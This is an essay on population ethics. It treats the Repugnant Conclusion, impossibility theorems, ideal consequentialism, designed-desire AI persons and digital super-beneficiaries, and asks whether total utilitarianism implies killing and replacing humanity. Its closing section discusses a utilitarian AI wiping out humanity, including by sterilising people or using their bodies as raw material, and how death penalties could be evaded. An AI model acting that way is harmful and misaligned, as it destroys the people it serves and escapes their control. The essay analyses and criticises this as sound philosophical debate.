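Ghatanathoah's other example is people who think the poor should have fewer children because of the cost to the welfare system, but who don't want to abolish the system. Ghatanathoah argues that if benign addition were obvious, these people would want to abolish welfare and encourage the poor to have large families, so that there would be more people and lower taxes.

One commenter called this evidence really weak, because people may limit their families out of selfishness or bad information, because neglected children burden others, or because they can do more good in other ways. The total view gives them a reason to have children, but other reasons can outweigh it. Ghatanathoah agreed that this was the weakest part of the post but maintained that most people's motive is moral. Ghatanathoah thinks people most prefer a child they can care for without great sacrifice, then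 no child, then a child who requires great sacrifice, and last a neglected child.

That ranking may well be accurate, but it doesn't follow that the neglected child's existence makes the world worse. Parents who neglect a child wrong her because they could have treated her better, and a person can condemn them and still think it good that she was born. Abolishing welfare would harm the people who already depend on it, so the political example isn't a benign addition.

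Ghatanathoah then suggested that mere addition might be impossible among humans. People want to live in a world where they don't have to choose between their own interests and helping others, and adding badly off people frustrates that wish even if nobody takes anything from existing people. This could explain why additions that seem harmless in theory bother us. The argument wouldn't apply to one-second creatures, because they aren't badly off by their own standards and never need help. Nor could anyone neglect a child that gets everything it wants.

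### What the impossibility theorems prove

Every view so far has had an unwelcome result, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that this is no accident. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, summarises his theorems while asking whether AI systems should use a single objective function to make decisions about human lives. According to a theorem from 2000, any complete ranking of populations has at least one of these six implications:

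- The Repugnant Conclusion.
- The Sadistic Conclusion, on which adding a few tormented people can be better than adding many people with worthwhile lives.
- An unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size, even though its total and average are lower.
- A population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- Adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
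- No number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's life falling from slightly good to slightly bad.

The total view has the first implication, and the average and critical-level views have the second.

A simpler theorem of Arrhenius's is close to the benign addition cases, and the same numbers illustrate its proof. Suppose some population of excellent lives, say the thousand humans at 100, is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Raising the humans to 101 and adding creatures at 1 doesn't make things worse. If there are enough creatures, a world where everyone has 1.2 is at least as good as that one, and a world with the same number of individuals at 1.3 is better still. So a world of lives barely worth living, at 1.3, is better than the thousand humans at 100, which contradicts the assumption.

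The proof doesn't add up well-being. Each of its four assumptions looks reasonable, but they can't all be true, so any consistent view must reject at least one or deny that all populations can be compared. The theorem doesn't show which assumption is false, so it doesn't show that P4 is true. It does mean that an odd implication isn't enough by itself to refute a rival to the total view. Ghatanathoah relies on this in arguing that hardly anything could be odder than the replacement conclusion.

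Even weaker versions of the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions are hard to avoid together. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) looks for a ranking that implies neither conclusion, then proves a new impossibility result for the weaker versions. In the weak Repugnant Conclusion, the huge population lives slightly above a critical level instead of slightly above zero. The paper shows that strongly avoiding the weak Sadistic Conclusion amounts to accepting utility independence, which roughly means that people whose lives are the same either way, such as the ancient Egyptians, don't affect the ranking. Utility independence and a few modest assumptions together imply the weak Repugnant Conclusion. Some may find this conclusion tolerable if the critical level is high enough.

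Eckersley prefers to give up completeness, the assumption that for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. He proves that at least two comparisons must stay open, because a single open one would be settled by the others through transitivity. The critical range from 0 to 5 ranks the equal world above the mixed one but leaves both unranked against the human world. Someone who gives up completeness in this way can deny that filling the world with satisfied creatures would improve it, but she can't say that it would make the world worse.

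## Whether some kinds of creature are more worth creating than others

Ghatanathoah argues that the world of satisfied creatures would be worse than the human world because of what the creatures are like, however good their lives are for them.

### Hanson's axiom

The argument starts from Robin Hanson's principle that moral creatures should exist. In *Morality Should Exist*, Hanson calls this an axiom that people will accept "no matter what your concept of morality". He allows that moral creatures might have to die out in extraordinary circumstances. Ghatanathoah guesses that Hanson was thinking of something like a choice between extinction and eternal torture.

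Ghatanathoah's version is more exact. If a population contains moral beings and everyone in it has positive well-being, it is better than any population without moral beings. A single human with a well-being of 1 would therefore be better than a trillion mice with 50 each.

The axiom doesn't apply to comparisons between two worlds that both contain moral beings. In Ghatanathoah's case with the mice, a few humans survive among the mice until the asteroid comes, so the axiom rules out only the final extinction. A total utilitarian could satisfy it by keeping one contented human alive. The axiom also doesn't apply if anyone in the human world has a bad life, which has been true of every human world so far.

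*The Value of Life* objects that one can coherently care about the welfare of every sentient being without caring whether that welfare results from anyone trying to be moral. Hanson also argued that morality evolved to help us survive, so a morality that leads to our extinction must be broken. The paper replies that even if evolution shaped our moral beliefs to spread our genes, spreading them need not be our goal.

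A reader of Ghatanathoah's post called the axiom "semantic noise", because an obligation has to belong to somebody and creatures that don't exist can't have one. Ghatanathoah rephrased it as a duty of existing moral creatures to ensure that others like them exist in future. Another reader pointed out that any agent has a practical reason to do this, since its goals are more likely to be achieved if it has successors who share them. For example, a paperclip maximiser would want more paperclip maximisers. Ghatanathoah agreed but thinks that creating moral beings is also worth doing for its own sake.

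The axiom requires a definition of a moral being. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that any system of values is a morality, in which case a galaxy of paperclip maximisers would satisfy it. Ghatanathoah counts a creature as moral only if it cares about the well-being of others as a final goal. A paperclip maximiser might look after people who made paperclips for it, but only for the sake of the paperclips. The one-second creature cares about nobody else, so it isn't a moral being either.

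### Ideal consequentialism

Ghatanathoah calls the full theory "ideal consequentialism" and admits that it is barely a rough framework. It holds that once creatures exist, we should maximise their well-being. When we decide whom to create, we should favour creatures that value things like love, friendship, knowledge, wisdom and cooperation, though they need not value all of these or value them in the same proportions.

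The list resembles an objective-list theory of well-being, but Ghatanathoah uses it to judge which creatures are worth creating. Ghatanathoah doesn't claim that friendship would be good for a paperclip maximiser, and thinks that forcing one to pretend to love people would achieve nothing. Friendship has value only for someone who wants it, so we promote it by creating creatures that want friends and then helping them find some.

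The two rules can conflict. If we mistakenly made a creature with strange values, we would owe it a good life even though it would have been better not to make it. Ghatanathoah gives the example of a species that wants to build giant cheesecakes. We might have to let its members build some, but we should limit their reproduction to leave resources for creatures with values closer to ours.

One commenter suggested a simpler way for a total utilitarian to protect humanity, which is to suppose that a happy human is worth about 100,000 happy mice. Ghatanathoah replied that we would then have to accept large harms to animals for the sake of small human gains. At that rate, a benefit worth a hundredth of a human life would justify destroying all the good in a thousand mouse lives. To avoid this, Ghatanathoah prefers two rules, giving humans and animals equal consideration once they exist but choosing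 to create humans rather than animals.

This protects humanity only until someone creates the mice. If someone else filled the galaxy with them, the first rule would require humans to give up a great deal for the mice, just as total utilitarianism does.

### Moore and Parfit on the best things

Ghatanathoah took the name from G. E. Moore's "ideal utilitarianism", an early twentieth-century theory that pleasure is only one of several things that are good in themselves. Moore thought the best of these were affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things. He also once argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. Ghatanathoah rejects that, because beauty needs somebody to appreciate it. A bigger difference is that Moore still told people to produce as much good as possible. Unless he added that some goods always take priority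 over others, the pleasure of enough drugged mice could outweigh any number of friendships.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) considered a view he called perfectionism, on which no gain in well-being can make up for the loss of the best things in life. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) tried to defend a strong form of lexical superiority. One good is lexically superior to another if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with *a* comes before every word beginning with *b*, whatever its other letters.

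A related argument against the Repugnant Conclusion, perfectionism, is that a world moving towards it would eventually lose its last symphony and its last great book. Ghatanathoah used to think this argument failed, because an enormous human population with lives barely worth living could still have symphonies, even if people heard them very rarely. The argument is much stronger against replacing humans with simple creatures. A creature that can enjoy a symphony takes far more resources to satisfy than a drugged rabbit, so a total utilitarian trying to save resources would stop making creatures that can enjoy symphonies, and the best things in life would disappear.

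### Which creatures qualify

Ghatanathoah readily judges a village of humans with worthwhile lives to be better than a galaxy of mice on heroin. Ghatanathoah just as readily considers an alien that had evolved humanlike values, or an AI that had them, far more worth creating than a human sociopath, and not only because the sociopath might hurt someone.

One reader objected that love and knowledge matter only because people like us value them. Ghatanathoah replied by imagining that a disaster kills everyone on Earth and another intelligent species evolves later. Ghatanathoah would want that species to have humanlike values even if its total well-being were lower, and would accept a small sacrifice before the disaster to bring this about. The reader answered that this just shows how much Ghatanathoah cares about the outcome. The example doesn't settle the dispute, because both expect people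 to make the same choice.

Another reader asked about a being with 19 of the 20 components of someone's morality, or with only five. Ghatanathoah suggested that a being with partial morality might be "partially worth creating". Most people would rather humanity survived than only the other great apes, but they would prefer the apes' survival to the extinction of all life. Ghatanathoah explained this by supposing that apes share some of our moral values.

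### Sharp thresholds

If creatures can be partly moral, it is hard to maintain that moral beings have absolute priority. Suppose we rank creatures from kind 20, which have all the components of morality, down to kind 0, which have none. Suppose also that a thousand creatures of kind 20 are better than any number of kind 0.

If no population of kind 0 is better than the original thousand, there must be at least one step where no number of extra creatures can make up for the loss of a single component. Otherwise, some large population of kind 19 would be better than the original thousand, some larger population of kind 18 would be better still, and after twenty steps we would reach a population of kind 0 better than the original thousand. But it is hard to believe that the difference between, say, 12 components and 11 could matter so much.

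Parfit discusses similar reasoning, which he calls the "Continuum Argument". His solution is that comparisons between populations can be imprecise. In the example, a huge population of kind 11 might be neither better nor worse than a small one of kind 12, nor exactly as good. Greater numbers would still not make up for the lost component, but we wouldn't have to say that the small population was better. Broome thinks the Continuum Argument is fallacious and that Parfit was wrong to treat it as a paradox.

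Absolute priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. If no amount of animal happiness can match the existence of moral beings, then a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of losing them seems to justify any sacrifice of animal happiness.

Ghatanathoah suggests that some values could have diminishing returns instead. Parfit describes views of this type for human populations, on which an extra worthwhile life is always good but its value falls as the population grows. Suppose the first happy mouse is worth one unit, and each later mouse is worth 0.999999 times as much as the one before. However many mice there are, their total value stays below

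1 / (1 − 0.999999) = 1,000,000 units.

If a village of humans is worth two million, no number of mice can match it, even though every mouse adds something. The disadvantage is that the ten-millionth mouse would add less than a twenty-thousandth as much as the first, though its life is just as good for the mouse. Its value would also depend on how many mice had lived before it, much as, under the average view, the value of a new child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

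### Other objections to the theory

A critic in the comments thought it ad hoc to maximise well-being when the population is fixed and do something else when it isn't. Ghatanathoah compared this with a rule that many people accept, which is to maximise satisfied preferences for creatures that have preferences and pleasure for those that don't. The comparison isn't very close, because that rule responds to differences between creatures, whereas ideal consequentialism may treat the same mouse differently before and after it exists. But most people think they owe more to an actual child than to a possible one, so the distinction wasn't invented to avoid the replacement conclusion.

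The same critic argued that the Repugnant Conclusion returns among creatures with all the right values, so adding more values to the list does not avoid it. The steps of benign addition and redistribution work just as well on love, health and happiness together, and repeating them leads to an enormous population with very little of each.

Ghatanathoah partly accepts this. The theory can include ideals about how well-being should be distributed, so it may still prefer ten humans with a well-being of 10 each (100 in total) to a hundred with 1.01 each (101 in total). In a discussion of an earlier post, Ghatanathoah conceded that a galaxy full of lives barely worth living might be better than one planet of excellent lives, but argued that nobody would have a duty to create that galaxy, because the same resources could create a better one with fewer people and better lives. Ghatanathoah would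 be satisfied with a theory that avoided killing and replacing people, even if it implied the Repugnant Conclusion.

The list of ideals also looks partial to humans. It favours a kind alien over a cruel human, as Ghatanathoah can point out, but only because the alien resembles the better sort of human. One reader proposed valuing variety instead. Solitary beings with unusual tastes might provide it using few resources, as might beings that live out one small fantasy for thirty seconds and die happy. Ghatanathoah conceded that, once there were enough creatures with humane values, it might be good to add others for variety. On this view, a few one-second creatures could be worth creating alongside humans, but not as replacements for them.

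### Building a creature to want its own death

A different reason not to make the one-second creature is that giving it that desire would wrong the creature itself. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, discuss a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it and is offended when one asks for a salad. They assume the cow has roughly human mental capacities.

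Schwitzgebel and Garza object that the cow values its life less than a pleasant meal for people who are only its equals. They blame its designers, and propose that any AI with humanlike moral status should have a proper appreciation of its own worth. They don't object that the cow could have had a longer, happier life in a meadow, because parents have no duty to create the happiest child they can, and there might have been no meadow available, leaving a short life as the only one the cow could have. A supporter of replacement would say much the same about one-second creatures.

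They find another case harder. Sun Probe is a conscious, intelligent machine whose first act is to begin a three-day plunge into the Sun. It needs its intelligence to revise its theories and adjust its sensors accordingly as it falls. Its designers gave it values that put the mission first, and it knows this and is glad they did. It will feel immense pleasure as it dissolves and sends back its last findings.

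A human scientist might think Sun Probe's mission worth dying for, and Sun Probe isn't giving up its life for someone else's whim. If it were dying only to test the temperature of a can of soda, Schwitzgebel and Garza would say that it valued its life far too lightly. The one-second creature wants to die, but not for the sake of anything else, even something that trivial. If it had a human's capacities, it would therefore seem to place no value at all on continuing to use them.

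Schwitzgebel and Garza explain what might be wrong with making Sun Probe by comparing it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and chooses solar science. By the time Second Probe launches itself at the Sun, it may be exactly like Sun Probe except for its memories. But it had time to question its values, while Sun Probe had only one second, which is too short even for a very fast digital mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that a machine able to reflect on its values as humans do should have an extended opportunity to explore and change them.

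Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, reaches a similar verdict about AI servants that want nothing except to serve. On an account of autonomy he takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, implanting a desire that someone is psychologically unable to shed is a form of compulsion. Humans may have a few desires like that, such as the desire for food, but we have many others. A creature whose only desire is an implanted one would have no autonomy on this account, whether or not it served anybody. Bales prefers an account based on respect, on which designers show disrespect when they direct a being's whole life towards satisfying their own desires. This account fits the cow better than the one-second creature, whose wish has nothing to do with what anyone else wants.

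### The case for designed desires

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends making artificial people who love doing our laundry. He sees no reason why a desire that came from a designer should be less one's own than the desire for food that evolution gave us. Labradors enjoy fetching because people bred them to, but the desire to fetch is still the dog's. He also imagines that natural selection eventually produces people who love helping others, and that a machine then builds an exact copy of one of them. It would be strange if only the original were free.

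Schwitzgebel and Garza, by contrast, think that Sun Probe and Second Probe differ in freedom even if the only other difference between them is their pasts. To support the idea that history matters, Bales uses Mele's example of a dean who hypnotises a relaxed student into becoming as industrious as her colleague. The two students now have similar minds, but only the colleague seems autonomous. Petersen could reply that the dean overrode desires the student already had, while Sun Probe never had any other desires to override. Petersen suspects that people object to designed desires because they confuse designing desires with brainwashing.

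Petersen also argues that we don't make the laundry-lover worse off by giving it that desire, since someone with different desires would have been a different person. It might be better to create someone with a richer life, but we could create both. If it were wrong to add a worthwhile but less than ideal life, Petersen says, we should prevent the births of animals, and humans should stop having children if a machine could make people capable of higher pleasures than ours. This is also a problem for ideal consequentialism, since it is hard to say why creatures that cared more about love and knowledge than we do shouldn't replace us.

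Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may do her no harm but still wrong her. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child would rather live as a slave than not exist. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, adds the case of a couple who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and kill it painlessly at nine, so that they can spend the money on other things.

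In these cases, the children presumably want to be free or to go on living, whereas the one-second creature gets exactly what it wants. The cases show that a worthwhile life doesn't excuse everything its creators do, but not that the creature's makers wrong it. Schwitzgebel answers that self-respect is good in itself. He thinks that changing the cow just enough for it to recognise its own worth would make the world better, leaving aside any distress this causes. He adds that it would be odd to have a duty to respect every person except oneself. He admits that this probably won't persuade a classical utilitarian, because a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering.

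Even Petersen rules out making people who crave tasks that are dangerous for them, and he thinks making Adams's cow is probably wrong. So a one-second creature with a human's capacities has few defenders outside utilitarianism.

A designer can avoid most of these objections by making the creature simpler. Schwitzgebel and Garza intend their rules about self-respect and freedom for machines with humanlike moral status. They also advise against making machines whose claim to that status is unclear, but they aren't sure whether to extend this caution to machines comparable to animals. A creature with the mind of a mouse is unable to appreciate its own dignity or reconsider its values, so the objection that its design keeps it from doing so doesn't apply. It can still feel pleasure, which is all a hedonist needs to count its life as a gain.

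## From a higher total to killing and replacing humanity

Most of the objections to designing a creature that wants to die don't apply to a mouse, but a total utilitarian still needs a reason to spend resources on mice instead of people. P5, the premise that easily satisfied lives yield more well-being per unit of resources than human lives do, would be such a reason.

### What a mouse costs

In the comments on Ghatanathoah's post, the critic who valued one happy person at about 100,000 happy mice was attacking P5. A total utilitarian has to agree that enough happy mice, perhaps a trillion, would outweigh a person, but this doesn't make mice a good use of resources, because a trillion mice eat far more than one person does.

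Suppose one happy person has as much well-being as *r* happy mice, and the person's resources could support *n* mice. Replacing the person with mice then multiplies well-being by *n*/*r*. The table assumes that *n* is 5,000.

| Mice equal in well-being to one person (*r*) | Well-being after replacement, as a share of the person's |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 500% |

At the critic's ratio, replacement destroys 95% of the well-being. The mice would be the better choice only if the ratio were below 5,000.

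Ghatanathoah answered that it takes much less to give a mouse pleasure than to satisfy a person's many complicated preferences. This suggests that *n* is large, but it doesn't show that *n* is larger than *r*. The critic's figure was only a guess too. The critic also expected most utilitarians to value relationships and art too highly to consider being drugged a good substitute.

Even if the critic is right, a world with enough mice ranks above ours on the total view. Many people will find that repugnant, but it is only the Repugnant Conclusion applied to mice. Ghatanathoah wanted to show the worse result that utilitarians ought to use the resources they actually have to replace people, and this requires P5.

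### Whether any creature could do better

Ruling out mice isn't enough to refute P5, because the critic would have to show that nobody could make a creature that turns resources into well-being more efficiently than humans do. Evolution shaped us to have offspring, so it would be surprising if it had also made us as efficient at producing well-being as any creature could be.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" as an objection to utilitarianism. A utility monster gains more from any sacrifice than others lose, so a utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice us all to it. Shulman and Bostrom find the name insulting and use "super-beneficiary" instead, for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. They describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, including thinking fast, feeling intense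 pleasure and having preferences that take few resources to satisfy.

Digital minds could also raise the total by needing less energy than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 months of digital life for every month of human life. If a digital mind had as much well-being per month as a person, replacing the person with digital minds would multiply the total by 120.

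The minds in this example could want the same things we want, so nobody would have to decide whether a one-second creature has a good life or how to compare its life with ours. P5 could therefore be true even if the Orthogonality Thesis were false. But the example assumes that a computer can have a mind with well-being. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now.

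Digital minds could also copy themselves as fast as people could build the hardware, and a newer version could immediately replace any deleted mind. Their designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade.

Shulman and Bostrom have a more general argument about size. Suppose the resources a mind uses are proportional to its size *s*, and its well-being is proportional to *s*^*a*. Its well-being per unit of resources is then proportional to *s*^(*a* − 1). If *a* is one half, a mind a millionth the size of ours has a thousandth of our well-being but uses a millionth of the resources, so it has a thousand times as much well-being per unit of resources. If *a* is one and a half, a mind a million times larger than ours has a billion times our well-being and uses a million times the resources, so it also has a thousand times as much per unit.

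For human-sized minds to be the most efficient, *a* would have to be above one for smaller minds and below one for larger ones. Shulman and Bostrom think this would be a suspicious coincidence, though less so on theories that define well-being in terms of human nature. Even if human-sized minds were the most efficient, the human brain might not have the best structure. Much of it processes detailed images, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people.

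The most efficient arrangement might look little like a life. A computer could simulate the moment when a man's girlfriend agrees to marry him and run it again and again, without simulating the rest of the relationship. Simulating relationships might also take a lot of computation. If a hundred simulated people all know each other, the computer has to keep track of 4,950 pairs, whereas a hundred hermits have no relationships to simulate. A utilitarian who values only pleasure couldn't object to the hermits if they were happy enough for the amount of computation they used.

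Many experts doubt that super-beneficiaries will matter soon. In the survey reported in *Futures with Digital Minds*, participants estimated what share of digital minds' total welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind is created. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%. Some participants expected technical barriers, or thought that welfare might grow more slowly than computing power. Others saw little commercial reason to build such minds when smaller, cheaper systems would be more useful.

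The survey defined super-beneficiaries as minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, regardless of efficiency. A mind with a human's capacity that ran on a hundredth of the energy could make P5 true without meeting this definition. P5 may even be more likely to hold if developers prefer many small minds that are cheap to run. The median forecast was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. But minds with a capacity for welfare can also be miserable, and about 20% of those who answered expected digital minds to have negative welfare overall. Replacing happy people with miserable minds would lower the total, however efficient the minds were.

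P5 is therefore doubtful for mice, but quite plausible for the best minds that people might one day be able to design.

### Killing and failing to create

Someone who accepts everything up to P5 can still deny P6, the claim that one ought to bring about the best available outcome even by killing.

Most people reject P6 in smaller cases. They think a doctor must not kill one patient and use her organs to save five others, and that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. On this view, people have a right not to be killed, and a better result doesn't override it. Some who believe in such rights allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, and a supporter of replacement can make the stakes as high as she likes by adding more creatures. But these exceptions are usually for preventing a disaster, and creatures that are never made don't suffer.

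Singer has argued that an animal is replaceable if it has no idea of itself as existing over time. Such an animal has no plans for its future, so killing it painlessly and creating another that is just as happy frustrates no plans and doesn't lower total happiness. A person isn't replaceable in this way, because she has hopes for her future and killing her frustrates them. The philosopher Michael Lockwood tested the claim about animals by imagining a company that supplies families with puppies. When a family goes on holiday, the company painlessly kills the puppy, and it delivers a new one when they return. Most people find this appalling, even if puppies have no plans for their future.

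The second half doesn't protect humans if we just add up well-being. Suppose a woman's remaining years contain 500,000 units of well-being, and the frustration of her hopes adds a loss of 100,000. The creatures that replace her then have to supply more than 600,000 units instead of 500,000. Ghatanathoah made a similar complaint in a discussion of an earlier post, agreeing with Singer's conclusion about humans but not seeing how his arguments could work against total utilitarianism.

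The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives existing people more protection. He thinks we have two kinds of reason to save a child's life. One is impersonal, because the world is better with more good life in it, and the other is concern for this particular child. Only the impersonal reason applies to creating a child. This explains why paying for fertility treatment is no substitute for paying for bed nets that protect children from malaria.

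We can express Chappell's view as a number *C* between 0 and 1, which is how much a benefit to someone we create counts relative to the same benefit to someone who exists anyway. On the total view, *C* is 1. Chappell is most comfortable with about 0.5 but could accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.5, killing a man with thirty good years left to create someone who will have fifty is a loss, because the fifty years count as only twenty-five.

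One reader argued that Chappell's figure should be higher, using the case of two women who want a child. One gets a baby from an artificial womb, and a doctor saves the other's newborn from dying. The reader thought the two events were almost equally good, since each woman ends up with a healthy child. Chappell agreed that they don't differ in retrospect, because by then both children exist, but he still thinks we have more reason beforehand to save the newborn.

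Chappell's view rules out replacing one person with a slightly happier one, but not with creatures that produce well-being far more efficiently. In the invented example from the start, one human life contained a million units of well-being, and the creatures that replaced it had fifty million. If *C* is 0.5, the creatures still count for twenty-five million. His view would rule out the exchange only if *C* were below 0.02. He also argues that a great many weak reasons to create people can add up to a very strong reason to prevent extinction, and reasons to create the creatures could add up in the same way. To rule out killing on any scale, he would need a right that no amount of well-being could outweigh.

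Even a right like that protects people only from being killed. Suppose a public fund pays a thousand people one unit each, which is just enough to live on. If nine thousand digital minds gain the same entitlement, the same fund can pay everyone only a tenth of a unit. A mind that can live on a hundredth of a unit does very well, but the people starve unless they have some other income. Shulman and Bostrom describe this danger for a universal basic income, and note that digital minds could also outvote us. They think we would need either to favour humans over minds with an equal moral claim or to limit how fast the minds reproduce. Such limits need not be unfair, since we would probably limit human reproduction too if people could easily make a baby every few minutes.

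The philosopher Nicholas Agar concludes that we have a reason not to create beings with stronger claims than ours, because we might then owe them everything.

### Whether replacement refutes utilitarianism

Negative utilitarians think we should minimise suffering and give no weight to happiness. Critics have objected since the 1950s that this implies a duty to kill everyone painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, faces an objection at least as strong.

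In the case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone has the power to wipe out humanity, or every creature on the planet that can feel, and to create new beings whose total well-being will be higher, perhaps only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the existing inhabitants don't suffer at all. If their future contains 100 units of happiness and their replacements' would contain 101, traditional utilitarianism implies that killing and replacing them is right.

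Traditional utilitarians sometimes have to approve of the killing when negative utilitarians don't. Suppose our future contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while a replacement population would have 300 of happiness and 100 of suffering. Replacement would raise the total, happiness minus suffering, from 90 to 200, so traditional utilitarianism favours it, but negative utilitarianism forbids it because suffering would rise too.

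Knutsson argues that killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots a man who is about to murder someone, and that killing to create happy beings doesn't do this. He doesn't believe that positive well-being exists, so he has little reason to want the extra happiness, but one can agree with him about killing without sharing that belief. He concludes only that people shouldn't reject negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism because of arguments like these. Someone who rejects both theories can accept this conclusion and his view of killing.

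Some utilitarians accept the implication. One commenter on Knutsson's argument compared our intuitions about such cases with the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle whose correct answer seems wrong to most people, which is no reason to give up probability theory. The commenter also asked what would be so bad about being vaporised in one's sleep if a perfect copy appeared a millisecond later. But the copy, unlike a one-second creature, would carry on the sleeper's friendships and plans.

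Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, is enthusiastic about successors to humanity. In Knutsson's translation, he pictures a night sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Tännsjö thinks we should step down if such beings could live far better lives than ours. Knutsson says that, as far as he knows, Tännsjö has never endorsed killing people to make room for them and may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind.

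A more common reply is that killing everyone would never turn out for the best in practice. Utilitarians need other people's cooperation, and anyone known to be considering such a plan would soon lose it. The attempt might also fail and leave the world worse. The philosopher R. M. Hare gave a related reply. He argued that utilitarians usually do the most good by developing firm moral habits rather than calculating the results of each act, and the right habits would rule out killing everyone.

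Knutsson answers that good habits don't make the killing wrong when it would produce the best result. He also thinks it might be best if a few people, such as a president or a dictator, were prepared to do it if enough well-being were at stake. The practical reasons against the killing are good ones for a utilitarian today, but they might not apply to a ruler with overwhelming power and reliable machines.

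Another reader of the debate imagined a version without coercion, in which nearly everyone has become a utilitarian, humans have settled the universe, and somebody invents a way to replace us with happier beings. Utilitarianism then seems to imply that people should volunteer to be replaced. The reader found this less repugnant because nobody has to be harmed against their will. So the replacement conclusion is horrifying partly because it involves killing people who want to live. But under P6, their refusal matters only through its effect on the total.

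### Keeping a share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise. They compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, it might be over 90% as good as having everything, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share enormous by present standards.

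Someone unsure which moral theory is right has a good reason to choose the split. The table shows each policy's score, from 0 to 1, under the total view and under a view where only humans matter.

| | Total view | Humans-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 0 | 1 |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

If she weights these scores by how likely she thinks each view is, the split has the highest weighted score whenever she gives the total view a probability between about 9.1% and 99.99%. But this assumes that equally much is at stake on both views. If she thinks a million times as much is at stake on the total view, giving everything to the super-beneficiaries scores highest even if she gives that view a probability of only 1%. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some ways of handling moral uncertainty have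 this result, though they find it more plausible that we should keep something for existing people.

A utilitarian who is certain of her theory can't use this reply. To her, the humans' 0.01% wastes resources that could support an immense amount of happiness, and P6 requires the best outcome, not one that is nearly as good. She could agree to the split as a bargain while humans were powerful enough to resist, but she would have no reason to keep to it once they weren't, unless breaking it would leave her worse off.

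One can also justify a share for humans without valuing anything except well-being, by making each group's gains count for less as the group becomes better off. Suppose the value of a group's well-being is the square root of its total, and super-beneficiaries get a thousand times as much well-being from each unit of resources as humans do. If *x* is the humans' percentage and *y* the super-beneficiaries', the best division maximises

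√*x* + √(1000*y*), where *x* + *y* = 100.

The humans then get about 0.1%. If the super-beneficiaries are ten thousand times as efficient, the humans get about 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With a logarithm instead of a square root, each group gets half.

This method needs a rule for deciding who counts as a group. If every individual is a group of one, humans as a whole get no protection, because each new super-beneficiary adds another source of value. And if a small group is rich enough and a huge one poor enough, the method can rank adding one comfortable member to the small group above doubling the well-being of everyone in the huge one.

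### What a utilitarian AI would do

Ghatanathoah thinks it "almost certain" that a utilitarian AI would wipe out humanity and make beings with simpler wants instead. This claim applies only to a machine whose final goal is the greatest sum of well-being. The Orthogonality Thesis allows for such a machine but gives no reason to expect one.

If someone did build a powerful AI with this goal, its actions would depend on its theory of well-being. If it counted every satisfied desire, it might well fill the universe with creatures that are easy to please. If it counted only pleasure, it would make hedonium, the matter that yields the most pleasure. In either case, humans would probably be an inefficient use of matter, and a true maximiser would have no reason to leave them even a small share of it.

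Knutsson says such an AI might kill us because we could interfere, because it could use our bodies as raw material, or by using up the resources we need. He also notes that an attempt to unleash it could go wrong and fill space with suffering, so a careful utilitarian might prefer a peaceful approach. This risk is a reason for a utilitarian not to rush to build the machine, but it wouldn't restrain a machine that was already in control and sure of its plans.

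In the same discussion of the earlier post, a commenter proposed subtracting a penalty for every death the AI caused. The same commenter saw that the AI might still replace us without killing anyone, by making people infertile and waiting a few generations. A designer could penalise infertility as well, but she would then have to think of every other way people might disappear.

Ghatanathoah's prediction is plausible for a machine with unlimited power and no goal except to increase the total. But "almost certain" is too strong for other machines that people might call utilitarian, since some might be uncertain about morality or give special weight to those who already exist.

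The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to think AIs that don't share human preferences would make the world worse. On her view, it matters whether the AIs are conscious and get what they want, not whether they want what we do. A conscious machine might enjoy making paperclips as much as a man enjoys buying an expensive watch.

Barnett thinks consciousness may not be rare. Octopuses are probably conscious, and their last common ancestor with us was a very simple worm, so consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. He also doubts that humans would use their power to maximise well-being. Few people want to create conscious beings for the beings' own sake, and many would rather leave nature alone than reduce the suffering of wild animals. AIs trained on human writing might share many of our moral ideas and could even be more utilitarian than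 we are.

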